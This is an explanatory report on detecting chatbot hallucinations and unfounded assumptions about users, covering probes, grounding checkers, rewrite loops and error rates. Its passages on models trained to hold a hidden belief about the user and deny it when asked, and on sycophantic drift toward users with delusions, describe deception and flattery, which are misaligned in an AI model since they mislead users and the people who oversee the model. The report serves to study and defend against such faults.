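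These results show that the models could produce plausible descriptions of a user, but not that they relied on those descriptions when answering. For evidence of that, Cheng and colleagues trained probes to predict the structured scores from the activations of two Llama models. Each probe's weights form a list of numbers, v, that points in the direction in which the assumption grows stronger. Adding a multiple of this list to the model's activations, h, strengthens or weakens the assumption while the model writes:

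h(steered) = h + α·v

A positive α strengthens the assumption and a negative one weakens it. Strengthening assumptions such as "the user is seeking emotional support" made the answers more validating, and weakening them made the answers less so. Steering within the main range of α lowered the score from a model that rates answer quality by at most about 10%. Steering directly against sycophancy lowered that score by more than 50% in the worst case, so changing the assumption seems to change the behaviour with less loss of quality.

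Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted objectivity made the answers vaguer, the opposite of what Cheng and colleagues expected. Steering also did little to stop models from accepting false beliefs about cancer, possibly because the models lacked the medical knowledge to correct them. The researchers acknowledge that their probes may have detected features of language that go along with an assumption rather than the assumption itself.

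Human agreement is also a weak test of whether a chatbot's assumption about its user is right. The researchers showed crowdworkers messages that hinted at a wish for reassurance. The workers expected reassurance or comfort 94% of the time when they thought of the message as addressed to another person, but 58% of the time when they imagined sending it to an AI system. The models' scores were closer to the expectations for a human listener. A model may therefore assume that the nurse wants comfort, and a human reviewer may agree, when the nurse wanted a list of things to try.

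A hidden check that uses this method should run in a separate copy of the conversation, because Cheng and colleagues found that having a model score its assumptions before it answered could make the answer more sycophantic. The check could also be repeated as a chat goes on. In eight very long conversations with users who had developed delusions, GPT-4o and Gemini increasingly scored the user as seeking support, companionship or agreement.

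### Assumptions a model won't admit

Asking a model what it assumes about the user works less well when training has taught it to avoid the subject. Neplenbroek and colleagues asked models "What is my gender?", and similar questions about age, race and social class, after conversations full of stereotyped hobbies and foods. The models named the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of answers, although their activations had shifted towards it. Indirect requests revealed more of these assumptions. After a chat with stereotypically Asian content, a user asked Llama for a story about attending a festival "from my culture", and the story featured Korean street food and K-pop.

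In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built a harder version of this problem. They trained some copies of Gemma 2 9B to answer every question as if the user were a woman, and others as if the user were a man, while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. A smaller model, acting as an auditor, then guessed which gender the trained model had assumed. Random guessing would be right half the time.

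The model's denials alone gave the auditor no useful evidence. The auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time with the best methods, which had the trained model continue text someone else had started instead of answering a question. Training had taught the model to deny the assumption when asked, but this didn't generalize well to continuing text.

Tools that translate the model's activations into words or concepts also helped, but less. A model may not need its assumption about the user's gender while it is refusing to discuss it, so the activations may reveal little at that moment. Some readings also pointed to both genders at once. A checker that reads activations would probably work better while the model is writing advice.

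The auditor had an easier job than a hidden check would, because it knew that the model had assumed a gender and only had to work out which one. Most chatbots have not been trained to assume a gender, and a model made to finish the sentence "This user is a" will probably name something even if it has assumed nothing. To avoid false alarms, a checker could run the same unfinished sentence after a neutral message and see whether the completion changes.

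### Reading the model's picture of the user

At several points in each scripted conversation, Neplenbroek and colleagues inserted the unfinished sentence "I think the gender of this user is" and read the model's activations before it could continue. A probe then classified the activations as female, male, non-binary or "no information". They built similar probes for age, race and social class, and trained all the probes on short introductions that either stated the user's group or left it out.

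Llama 3.1 8B retained stated facts well in neutral conversations, where its probes identified the right group more than 90% of the time. It retained them less well when they conflicted with stereotypes. If a user introduced himself as a man and then talked about hobbies associated with women, the model might come to represent him as a woman. In such conversations, the probe indicated the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time.

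Stereotypes influenced Gemma 2 9B more. For several groups, including non-binary users, the probe predicted the stereotyped group 56% to 74% of the time and the user's stated group only 24% to 39%. The effect partly carried over to Gemma's answers. The share of its replies to indirect questions that mentioned the stereotyped gender rose by 8 to 26 percentage points across gender combinations.

A probe is useful for catching conflicts with what the user has said, because the checker can compare the reading with the user's own statement. If the record contains "I'm a man" and the probe reads "female", the checker can flag the draft for a closer look without having to judge how strongly a hobby suggests the user's gender.

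The probes are harder to trust when users have stated nothing about themselves and the correct reading is "no information". Gemma's probe read "Asian" in 98.8% of cases after conversations with stereotypically Asian items and in 7.4% after neutral ones, which is clear evidence that the stereotypes had an effect. But in neutral conversations, about topics such as bread and films, the age probes for both Llama and Gemma drifted towards "child", and Gemma's other readings became more random as the chat went on. A checker that acted on every such reading would raise many false alarms.

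Neplenbroek and colleagues also used the probes to correct the model's picture of the user by steering it towards the group the user had stated. Their method resembles Cheng and colleagues', and uses the probe's weights for that group as the steering direction. After steering, the stated group was the model's most likely completion in more than 77% of conversations, and in every conversation for many groups. Steering too strongly degraded the answers until they contained only the group's name.

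Steering towards "no information" mostly failed. Replies to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often than before. The nurse would need this correction because they haven't stated a gender. Until someone finds a way to make it work, deleting "As a mother" from the draft is probably more reliable than trying to remove the assumption from the model.

### Changing one detail

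A probe can show that a model represents the nurse as a woman, but not that this affected the reply. A more direct test is to change only one detail about the user, such as replacing "nurse" with "security guard", and compare the new reply with the original. If the advice about children disappears, the word "nurse" probably prompted it.

One pair of answers proves little, because a model's answers vary even when the message stays the same. Suppose the checker generates ten answers for each job, and six of the answers to the nurse mention children but only one of the answers to the security guard does. If the job made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 6% of the time. The result suggests that the job matters, but a careful designer would generate more than ten answers for each version.

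Rare assumptions are even harder to detect. Even the model trained to assume that its users were women did so in fewer than 7% of its answers. At a rate of 7%, a sample of ten answers would include at least one such answer only about half the time.

A difference between the answers can be justified. If the changed message came from a lorry driver, the reply should include more about the danger of driving while tired, because the job makes that relevant. The checker has to decide whether the detail justifies the difference, which it can do by going back to the record. The word "nurse" in the record, for example, doesn't justify a reference to children.

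The checker can also add a detail to the user's message, such as "I don't have children," and compare the new reply with the original. If the reply doesn't change, the original probably didn't depend on the user being a parent, but if the new reply drops a paragraph about school mornings, the original did.

Researchers often use this kind of comparison to study models. Neplenbroek and colleagues compared conversations that followed the same templates but contained either neutral or stereotyped items. In the audit of replies to people in distress, researchers added a single sentence about the writer's identity. Cheng and colleagues tested their probes in a related way, by adding an instruction to assume, or not to assume, that the user wanted something such as emotional support. Readings from 61 of the 63 probes differed significantly in the expected direction. These experiments averaged results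 over many conversations, whereas a hidden check has to judge one draft. Because the test requires generating extra answers, it is better suited to trying out a chatbot before release, or to messages where a wrong assumption could do serious harm.

### Rules in the chatbot's instructions

The easiest approach is to tell the model not to make unfounded assumptions and to check its own draft. In May 2026, a GitHub user called mkaramuk posted *Gemini System Prompt* (2026), a text that appears to contain such rules for Google's assistant. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company gives a chatbot before the conversation starts.

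Google does not appear to have confirmed the text, and one commenter dismissed it as a hallucination. Chatbots can invent their own instructions, but an invented text of this length would probably come out differently each time, so the existence of other copies makes pure invention less likely. Tabbit's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Web 端官方系统提示词与交互组件规范* (2026), a page from the maker of an AI browser, reproduces a shorter version with almost the same wording. It credits a GitHub collection of leaked prompts and dates the original to 18 May, three days before mkaramuk's post. The two could still share a single source. Four days after mkaramuk, Coxxs (2026) posted another supposed Gemini prompt with the same rules about follow-up questions and secrecy but no section on personal data. The extracted text is therefore probably at least partly genuine, but it may apply only to some versions of Gemini.

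The rules on personal data have five steps. The model first decides whether using the data would improve the answer, and leaves it out of purely factual replies. It then selects only the facts it needs, starting with a history of the user's corrections, which override older data. Under a "Zero-Inference Rule", it may use only facts related to the question and must avoid "speculative reasoning or multi-step logical leaps". It also mustn't apply preferences from one part of the user's life to another, or combine facts such as the user's job and taste in films unless asked.

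The model is instructed to treat each remaining fact "as an immutable fact, not a springboard for implications". In the case of the user who bought concert tickets for a brother, Gemini would be able to rely on the purchase but not assume that the user loves heavy metal. Calling the facts "immutable" is risky, though, because memory systems often store false or outdated ones. If something important is missing, the model should give a partial answer and ask for the missing information. It should also offer options beyond the user's known interests, which might have prevented the trip to Australia from being planned around coffee shops.

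Under a separate rule, the model must never infer sensitive traits from the user's searches or YouTube activity, or mention them unless the user explicitly asks. The list includes health, race, national origin, immigration status, religion, caste, sexual orientation, transgender or non-binary status, criminal history, political affiliation, trade union membership and low income. The rule agrees with Google's stated aim for sensitive matters. Pregnancy is on the list, but being a parent or a woman isn't, so the phrase "As a mother" would have to fail under the general rules against speculation.

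Just before it answers, the model has to fill in a checklist and keep it out of the reply. The checklist should cover every rule, but it spells out only four failures: using a forbidden phrase, using personal data that adds nothing, including sensitive data without a request, and ignoring a correction. It doesn't spell out the most important failure here, making a claim about the user without evidence. A designer could add the question "Which of the user's words support each claim I make about them?"

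No published test shows how well these rules work. The same model writes and checks the draft, so an assumption that seemed natural during writing may seem natural again during the check. The self-audits in MirageBench are somewhat encouraging, but the models ran them as a separate step after finishing the answer.

The forbidden phrases include "Based on", "Since you" and "You've mentioned". The aim, according to the text, is to imitate how people who know each other use shared knowledge without announcing it. The rule would forbid the corrected opening of the reply to the nurse, "Since you work nights, you need a bedroom that is properly dark". That wording shows the user which fact the advice depends on, so a user who had moved to day shifts could correct it at once. The rule also conflicts with what Google told users in January 2026, that Gemini would try to "reference or explain the information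 it used" from connected sources so that users could verify it.

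## When the check runs and what it does with a failed claim

In the supposed Gemini prompt, the model runs its checklist just before it answers. A check can also run before the model starts writing, while it writes, or after the answer is on screen. The timing affects how long the user waits, how much the check costs, and what the user may have read before the check finds a fault.

| When the check runs | Added delay | Cost | What the user may already have read |
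|---|---|---|---|
| Before writing | Hundredths of a second | One small classifier | Nothing |
| During writing, sentence by sentence | The first sentence arrives late, but later ones usually don't | A check per sentence, plus any text the model has to write again | Earlier sentences that passed |
| After a full draft | All the writing time plus the check | One check of the whole answer, plus repairs | Nothing |
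| After display | None | The same check, plus a way to deliver corrections | Everything, including the fault |

### Before, during and after writing

Before the chatbot writes its answer, there are no claims to test, so the system can only decide whether the answer will need a check. A poem about autumn, for example, doesn't need a search for outside evidence. Asking the user about an ambiguous request also takes the least work at this stage. But the system could skip checks that are needed. It could treat a letter of recommendation as a creative task, for instance, though in MirageBench nearly half of the claims in such letters went beyond what the user had said. It would be safer to skip only the search for outside evidence and still compare claims about the user with the record of stated facts.

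Checking during writing can stop an error from spreading. In *From Architecture to Output* (2026), three models each answered 200 short factual questions. In 128 of the 600 responses, the model stated a wrong fact and then made at least one more claim that built on it. The same could happen in the night-shift draft, with "As a mother" leading to advice about the school run. If the system stops at "mother", it only has to fix those three words, because the advice hasn't been written yet.

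A probe can run at this stage, and so can a search if the system limits it to doubtful sentences. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) describes systems that draft the next sentence, look for words the model was unsure of, search for evidence and rewrite the sentence. The system also has to go back far enough to correct the first mistake. If the model has already named the wrong person, changing only the words that follow may produce a fluent sentence about the wrong person.

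A checker that waits for the full draft can compare sentences with each other. If the reply recommends dark glasses in one paragraph and warns against them in another, a checker that reads one sentence at a time could pass both. Waiting also prevents the user from seeing any fault the checker detects, but the user has nothing to read until the check is finished.

Some systems show text before the check finishes. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two settings for Amazon's cloud filters. By default, the filters scan each chunk of an answer before the user sees it. In the other setting, the system shows each chunk at once, scans it in the background and blocks later chunks if it finds a problem. With that setting, the nurse might read about the Oslo trial before the answer broke off, and would miss a later correction if she or he had stopped reading. Google's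 visible double-check button helps only users who press it.

### A delay budget for a streamed answer

Chatbots usually stream their answers, showing the words as the model writes them. Suppose an answer has ten sentences of 20 words each. The model writes a sentence in 0.5 seconds, and the user reads one in 5 seconds. If the system holds back each sentence until it passes, the first one appears after:

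delay = writing time + checking time

The table compares a small checker that takes 0.15 seconds per sentence with a search-based one that takes 3 seconds. All the figures are hypothetical.

| Method | First sentence appears | Last sentence appears |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Small checker, sentence by sentence | 0.65 seconds | 5.15 seconds |
| Search, several sentences at once | 3.5 seconds | 8 seconds |
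| Search, one sentence at a time | 3.5 seconds | 30.5 seconds |
| Search after the full draft, all sentences at once | 8 seconds | 8 seconds |

Searching for one sentence at a time would cause little noticeable delay after the first sentence, although it looks like by far the slowest option, because a new sentence arrives every 3 seconds and takes the user 5 seconds to read.

Repairing a failed sentence uses up some of that lead. Suppose the third sentence fails at 9.5 seconds. Rewriting it takes 0.5 seconds and checking it again takes 3, so it appears at 13 seconds. The user doesn't finish the second sentence until 13.5 seconds, so they notice no delay. If the rewrite also fails, the next version arrives at 16.5 seconds, and the user waits 3 seconds. The model may also have to rewrite any later sentences that built on the failed one.

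### HaluGate, step by step

HaluGate combines a check before writing with one after the full draft. Developers released it in December 2025 for vLLM, open-source software that companies use to run language models. vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* explains how it works:

1. A classifier reads the user's request and decides whether the answer will need fact-checking. "When was Einstein born?" does, but a request to debug computer code doesn't.
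2. If the chatbot calls a tool, such as a database or a search engine, HaluGate keeps the result as evidence.
3. A detector reads the evidence, the question and the finished answer, and marks each token of the answer as supported or unsupported. It then joins neighbouring unsupported tokens into phrases.
4. An entailment model compares each marked phrase with the evidence. If the evidence contradicts the phrase or doesn't mention it, the flag stays. If the evidence supports the phrase, HaluGate drops the flag as a false alarm.

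In vLLM's example, a tool returns the correct dates and height for the Eiffel Tower, but the chatbot writes that the tower was built in 1950 and is 500 metres tall. HaluGate marks "1950" and "500 meters" as contradictions.

The classifier was right on 96.4% of its validation examples. The detector is much weaker, with an F1 score of 59%. According to vLLM, it misses nearly half of hallucinations, and a third of its flags are wrong. The entailment model can remove wrong flags but can't catch hallucinations the detector missed, so the complete system must also miss nearly half. vLLM gives no accuracy figure for the complete system.

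The delay is short.

| Step | Typical delay (median) | Slow case (99th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the request | 12 ms | 28 ms |
| Extract the evidence | 1 ms | 3 ms |
| Find unsupported tokens | 45 ms | 89 ms |
| Compare phrases with the evidence | 18 ms | 42 ms |
| Total | 76 ms | 162 ms |

The detector alone takes longer when there is more evidence to check, about 125 milliseconds for 4,000 tokens and 365 for 16,000. By comparison, vLLM estimates that using GPT-4 as a judge would take 2 to 5 seconds and cost 1 to 3 cents per request. It also reports a 72.2% efficiency gain from skipping non-factual requests, but doesn't explain how this follows from its estimate that such requests make up about 35% of the total.

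HaluGate can check claims only against the supplied material. If the chatbot wrote the night-shift reply from memory, HaluGate would have nothing to compare it with. It would add about 12 milliseconds and label the whole reply "unverified", without checking the claim about the Oslo trial. If the chatbot had searched first, the detector might find that the results don't mention the trial.

Checking claims about the user requires a change to the design. The entailment model compares phrases only with tool results, so it would find no support for either "mother", which the chatbot assumed, or "working nights", which the user stated. Adding the record of facts the user has stated to the evidence would let the model distinguish between the two.

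When HaluGate finds a fault, it can add a warning to the technical headers sent with the answer, put a warning in the answer itself, block the answer, or only log the problem. It doesn't repair the answer, but the headers list the flagged phrases, so the company's own software could use them to start a repair.

### Choosing an action

A system that can edit the draft has more choices.

| Action | Use in the night-shift answer | Main risk |
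|---|---|---|
| Pass | Keep the advice about a dark bedroom | A missed fault reaches the user |
| Delete | Remove the sentence about Oslo | Useful material disappears with it |
| Soften | Write "dark glasses may help" | A weak claim survives behind a hedge |
| Rewrite from evidence | Describe a real study instead | The new sentence misstates the study |
| Regenerate | Write the whole reply again | The new reply invents something else |
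| Decline | Tell the user that the chatbot can't answer reliably | The user loses sound advice |
| Ask | "Does anything at home wake you during the day?" | The question wastes the user's time |

The system should delete or replace an invented citation. Softening it doesn't work, because "a 2021 trial in Oslo may have found" still implies that the trial exists. Asking the nurse doesn't help either. A replacement has to start from a real study and report its findings. Keeping "52 minutes longer" and attaching a real paper to it only makes the invention harder to detect.

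An unfounded assumption is different because only the user has the missing evidence. Softening the phrase to "as someone who may be a mother" would be absurd. Neutral wording is usually enough, since the advice about a dark bedroom is the same for everyone. The system should ask a question only if the answer would change the advice. Even then, it can ask about the practical problem, as in the table, rather than whether the nurse is a mother.

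After both repairs, the reply might read: "Since you work nights, you need a properly dark bedroom. If children or other people at home wake you during the day, earplugs may help." The checker should test the advice about earplugs too. The advice about dark glasses stays out unless a separate search finds evidence for it.

When only one detail fails, the chatbot rarely needs to decline the whole question. In Huang's example, a document states where an event took place but not when, so the chatbot can give the place and withhold the date. A related method, conformal factuality, splits a draft into claims and removes the least reliable ones, using a threshold set on earlier examples to keep errors below a chosen rate. This guarantee holds on average across similar questions, not for each answer, and an answer with very little content can meet it.

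Blocking can also remove harmless answers. NVIDIA's *Prevent LLM Hallucinations with the Cleanlab Trustworthy Language Model* demonstrates a shop's chatbot that replaces any answer scoring below 0.7 with an apology or passes the customer to a person. When a customer asks for a phone number that isn't in the shop's policy document, the chatbot replies that it can't provide one. This reply scores 0.45, so the system blocks it. NVIDIA presents the result as a success because the reply wasn't grounded in the document. Passing the customer to a person would be useful here, but an apology would only replace one refusal with another.

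Regenerating works best when the second attempt has new information, such as a search result or the checker's reason for rejecting the claim. Some methods instead have the model criticise its own draft, or answer verification questions separately so that the draft's wording influences it less. Both still rely on the same model's memory. Huang cites tests on reasoning tasks in which retrying without outside feedback could preserve errors or add new ones.

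### How a rewrite can add errors

Even a rewrite based on good evidence can change too much. Huang compares two editing programs given the same drafts and evidence. On answers to questions from the Natural Questions dataset, a trained editor called EFEC raised the score for source support by 12.9 points but fully preserved the draft's intent in only 16% of cases. RARR, which is meant to change only unsupported claims, raised the score by 8 points and preserved the intent in 90%. RARR's result is probably better for a hidden check, because a user who never sees the draft can't notice what the program removed.

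Small corrections can mislead too. Microsoft sells a check that uses supplied sources to correct text. In an example from Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, a user asks for the current interest rate, and the draft gives 5%. The source reads, "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." The corrected answer is "The interest rate is 4.5%." The number now matches the source, but the answer omits the date, so a user who reads it later has no warning that the rate may have changed.

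In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) measured how often rewriting does harm. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease from memory. GPT-4.1-mini, a cheaper model, compared each claim with passages from European guidelines, and GPT-5.4 rewrote the claims that failed. This repeated until no claim failed, up to three rounds. The researchers tried four ways of retrieving the passages and ran each three times, which produced 1,920 final answers at about 1.7 cents each.

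People then examined the rejected claims. Of 59 distinct invented claims, rewriting fully corrected 38 and made eight weaker and more defensible. Six remained unresolved, and rewriting introduced an error in four cases. The checker had also rejected 75 distinct claims that agreed with the guidelines, and rewriting turned 15 of these into errors. If a checker wrongly rejects a correct dose, a rewrite can't both satisfy the checker and stay correct.

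The final answers contained 49 genuine errors that the checker still rejected. Rewriting had introduced 17 of them, or 35%. Of the 1,920 answers, 32, or 1.7%, contained at least one of these errors, which is a good result for a process that takes little compute. But this count leaves out errors that the checker accepted, so the true share of faulty answers must be higher.

Masimov and colleagues had a stronger model recheck the rejected claims against the same evidence. Of the 44 rejections that led to a harmful rewrite, its verdict differed on 45.5%. Rewriting a claim only when both models reject it could therefore avoid almost half of these harmful rewrites, but it would also leave some invented claims in place.

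### Stopping the loop

A rewritten answer needs another check, which may reject something else and prompt another rewrite. Without a limit, this cycle could continue forever. Masimov and colleagues allowed up to three rounds, and this limit was rarely a problem because answers needed 1.3 rounds on average. Between 85% and 95% of runs ended with no rejected claims, depending on how the system retrieved evidence. Some of those answers may still have been flawed, because a rewrite can make a claim too vague to reject or replace one error with another that the checker misses.

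A live chatbot should probably allow one rewrite, given the delay budget above. It should stop early if a rewrite repeats a version that already failed. The second check has to cover the changed sentence and anything that depends on it. A simple text comparison can confirm that the rest of the answer is unchanged.

The system also needs a rule for claims that still fail at the limit. The cardiology process left them in the answer. Deleting them would have removed the 49 errors along with 27 claims that the checker had rejected by mistake. For medical advice, deletion seems a reasonable trade, provided the remaining text still makes sense. If the failed claim is the whole point of the answer, the chatbot should decline to answer.

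### Customer service at AFAS

AFAS, a Dutch software company, had a chatbot draft replies to customers, and employees checked each draft before sending it. *New framework verifies AI-generated chatbot answers* (Fransen, 2026) describes an automatic check that AFAS and the University of Groningen developed to speed this up. The researchers spent a day with the support staff to learn how they judged answers, then built a system that imitates those judgements using the company's internal documents. It filters out clear mistakes so that staff have fewer drafts to read.

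*Is Our Chatbot Telling Lies?* (Lassche, Overeem and Rastogi, 2024) reports a test of the check on 154 answers. The check caught 55% of the very untrue answers but also discarded 21% of the fully true ones. It would work poorly in a system that sent answers straight to customers, since 45% of the very untrue answers would get through. It is more useful when an employee can catch the errors it misses and write a reply when it discards a good draft.

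The university projects that the system could save up to 15,000 working hours a year on yes-or-no questions and requests for instructions. The researchers found that the check depends heavily on good internal documentation, and that an answer can look correct while missing an important detail.

### Microsoft's second reviewer

Microsoft uses a second model to review long reports from Researcher, its agent that searches the web and a user's work files. It announced this feature, called Critique, in March 2026. According to Microsoft's support page, GPT writes the report and Claude reviews it before delivery. Users choose Critique from a menu, so they know the report is reviewed. According to the same page, the feature is still open only to members of an early-access programme.

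The reviewer, a second model, checks for reliable sources, missing material and key claims without precise citations, then writes an improved version of the report. Microsoft's *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) compares this setup with single-model Researcher on 100 research tasks, each run five times. Factual accuracy rose by 2.58 points, breadth and depth by 3.33 and presentation by 3.04, so the second model seems to edit at least as much as it checks facts.

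These are Microsoft's own results, although researchers from Perplexity and universities designed the benchmark. GPT-5.2 graded the reports, so the scores depend on another model's judgement. Microsoft doesn't report how much time or computing the review adds. A delay matters less here than in a chat, because people expect a research report to take a while.

### Checks sold by cloud providers

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell checks that other companies can add to their chatbots. Like HaluGate, their grounding checks compare an answer with material the customer supplies. If the chatbot hadn't already searched for the Oslo trial, none of them would look it up. The companies' documentation explains how to use these checks but gives no error rates.

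AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes a check that scores an answer for grounding in the source and relevance to the question. The customer sets a minimum for each score, such as 0.7, and the system either blocks answers that fall below it or only reports them. The basic version marks answers down for reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing, so it might penalise "you probably sleep during the day" after the nurse had mentioned night shifts. A newer version allows for reasoning and conversation.

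Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a faster check, designed to take less than half a second, which is short enough to run on each sentence of a streamed answer. The check skips sentences that make no factual claim, such as "Here is what I found", and treats each remaining sentence as one claim. In Google's example, "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet" fails as a description of *Titanic*, although Winslet was in the film. A chatbot that deleted every failed sentence would therefore also delete the correct information about Winslet.

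Microsoft's check has a fast mode for live use and a slower one that explains each flag. Its automatic correction goes furthest of the three because it returns repaired text, not just a score. Microsoft announced the correction feature in September 2024, in katelynrothney's *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations*, and the documentation still labels it a preview. The check officially supports only English.

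Amazon also sells Automated Reasoning checks, which turn a company's policy into formal rules and use logic to test answers against them. They suit questions such as whether a customer qualifies for a refund. AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025). That figure is the maker's best case and doesn't measure the share of wrong answers the checks catch. Good results also require a well-written policy, as AWS acknowledges in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026).

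According to AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*, these checks return findings but never block an answer themselves. The customer's software decides whether to show the answer, rewrite it or ask the user a question. HKU SPACE's *Automated Reasoning checks rewriting chatbot reference implementation*, a repost of an AWS announcement, describes a sample chatbot that rewrites answers using the checker's feedback, asks clarifying questions and keeps a log. It also has a screen where developers can watch the successive rewrites.

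## How accurate the checks are, and why they miss

How well a check works in a chatbot depends on its recall, its false positive rate and how often the chatbot makes things up. Even a check with fairly low error rates can produce mostly false alarms if the chatbot rarely makes things up.

### What the error rates mean for 1,000 answers

Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 answers of 20 claims each and invents 5% of the claims, a rate chosen only for illustration. That makes 1,000 invented claims and 19,000 sound ones. A checker with 70% recall and a 10% false positive rate, similar to the best probe on long answers, would catch 700 of the invented claims and miss 300. It would also flag 1,900 sound claims, so only 700 of its 2,600 flags would be right, a precision of about 27%.

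Most users would see false alarms. An average answer contains 19 sound claims. If errors are independent, a checker that wrongly flags 10% of sound claims has about a 14% chance (0.9^19) of passing all 19, so about 86% of such answers would get at least one false flag. In practice, false flags probably cluster in answers on difficult subjects, so fewer answers would be affected, but those answers would have more false flags each.

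The company could raise the threshold so that the checker flags only the highest scores. The table shows the results if this lowers recall to 50% and the false positive rate to 2%. It also shows what happens if the chatbot invents only 1% of its claims.

| Claims invented | Threshold | Fabrications caught | Fabrications missed | Sound claims flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Original | 700 | 300 | 1,900 | 27% |
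| 5% | Stricter | 500 | 500 | 380 | 57% |
| 1% | Original | 140 | 60 | 1,980 | 7% |
| 1% | Stricter | 100 | 100 | 396 | 20% |

At the stricter threshold, about 32% of answers with 19 sound claims get a false flag, down from 86%. But the stricter threshold also lets 200 more fabrications reach users when the chatbot invents 5% of its claims.

Some assumptions about the user are rarer still. Kempf and colleagues' results suggest that even a model trained to assume the user is female does so in fewer than 4 of every 1,000 everyday answers. At the original error rates, a checker that judged whole answers would catch about three of those four and wrongly flag about 100 others.

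Strong models can raise far fewer false alarms. *HalluPeer* (2026) tested detectors on real scientific peer reviews containing 20 hallucinations. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 17 of them with a false positive rate of 0.3%. A smaller model trained for the task caught all 20, but its false positive rate was 22.1%. If these rates held for the 1,000 answers with 5% fabrications, Opus would have a precision of about 94% and the smaller model about 19%. With so few hallucinations in the test, though, Opus's true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 95%. The smaller model could also screen the claims first and pass about a quarter of them to Opus, which would save most of the cost of checking everything with a frontier model.

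A cheaper checker did much worse on medical answers. Masimov and colleagues examined all 606 flags that GPT-4.1-mini raised on first drafts in their heart disease experiment. Only 284 (47%) marked real errors. In 235 cases, the claim agreed with the guidelines and the checker was wrong. Another 50 claims were correct according to a different source, and 37 followed a different version of the guidelines. A doctor who did not see the checker's verdicts reviewed 100 claims it had accepted and found five errors. The sample deliberately included claims that a second model disputed. After correcting for this, the researchers estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%).

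Together, these figures imply that about 5% of all claims were wrong, and that the checker caught roughly 39% of the errors and flagged about 2% of the sound claims. The share of errors caught could be as low as 23% or as high as 75%, because the doctor's sample was small. Most of the errors were close to correct. Of 59 distinct errors, 25 were wrong numbers, such as thresholds or doses, and 14 misstated the strength or logic of a recommendation. Only six cited part of a guideline for something it didn't contain. A slightly wrong number, such as 175 beats per minute instead of 170, is harder to detect than a trial that never happened.

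### What the theorems rule out

Two theoretical results help to explain why detection is hard, but both apply to narrower situations than a chatbot with a checker.

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) studies a detector that receives true statements one at a time and can check whether the model would produce any given statement. After each example, the detector guesses whether the model ever produces a false statement. It succeeds if its guesses eventually become right and stay right, even if nobody can tell when that point has come.

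They prove that such a detector can succeed only if it could also work out, from true examples alone, which of the possible sets of truths is the real one. Computer scientists call this second problem language identification, and work going back to E. Mark Gold in 1967 shows that it is unsolvable for most collections of possibilities.

For example, imagine an endless register of trials numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Either all of them are real, or the real ones stop at some number. A model treats every trial as real, and the detector sees only real trials, sometimes with repeats. After it has seen trials 1 to 500, the real ones might stop there or continue. If the detector flags the model whenever no new trial has appeared for a while, it will repeatedly flag a correct model during long gaps. If it waits for proof, it will never flag a model that is wrong, because no real trial can show that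 trial 501 is invented.

The difficulty disappears if the examples also include false statements labelled as false. The detector can then classify the model as sound until a labelled falsehood appears that the model would produce. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this works for every countable collection of possible truths, but they assume that the labels contain no mistakes and that every possible statement eventually appears. Real training data meets neither condition. The data used to train probes, for example, contains labelling mistakes. The theorem still supports training detectors on labelled errors.

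The other result concerns the model that writes the draft. Kalai and colleagues compare how often a model produces errors with how often it misjudges statements in a test. Half of the test statements are valid and half are randomly chosen errors, and the model counts as accepting a statement if it gives it a probability above a fixed cutoff. They prove that:

error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

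The last term, δ, measures how much the model's probabilities differ from its training text at that cutoff. A birthday question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates. A model that misjudges 10% of birthday statements must therefore give wrong birthdays at a rate of at least 19.5% minus δ.

The bound applies most clearly to a model that has finished only its first stage of training, because that stage tends to make δ small. Later training can increase δ and weaken the bound. For example, a model that always answers "I don't know" has a large δ, so the bound doesn't imply that it makes errors. The bound guarantees errors when a model's judgement is poor, but a model with good judgement may still make them.

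Neither theorem covers a checker that can search. Karbasi and colleagues' detector has to determine whether a model ever errs, and today's chatbots are already known to err. The checker in the night-shift example has to check only one trial in Oslo, and it can search a trial registry. Kalai and colleagues' bound helps predict how many fabrications a draft will contain, but not how many a separate checker will miss, because the checker may have evidence that the writing model lacked.

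Search doesn't always prevent errors either. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model can still gain by guessing when its search finds nothing, and that search may not help with tasks such as counting the letters in a word. Karpowicz (2025) argues in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* that no signal inside a model can certify truth in the worst case. A checker with outside evidence can sometimes certify that the evidence supports an answer, but the answer may still be false if the evidence is wrong, and the evidence may not cover every true answer.

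### When two models make the same mistake

A second model, such as the reviewer in Microsoft's Critique, adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Language models learn from much of the same text, so a reviewer that has learned a common misconception may approve it in another model's draft.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Among 349 models on another, where most questions had ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Some of this agreement may come from questions where the answer key was wrong and both models were right.

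Models from the same company made the same errors more often. So did more accurate models, even from different companies, which suggests that shared errors may become more common as models improve. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers both accept a false claim:

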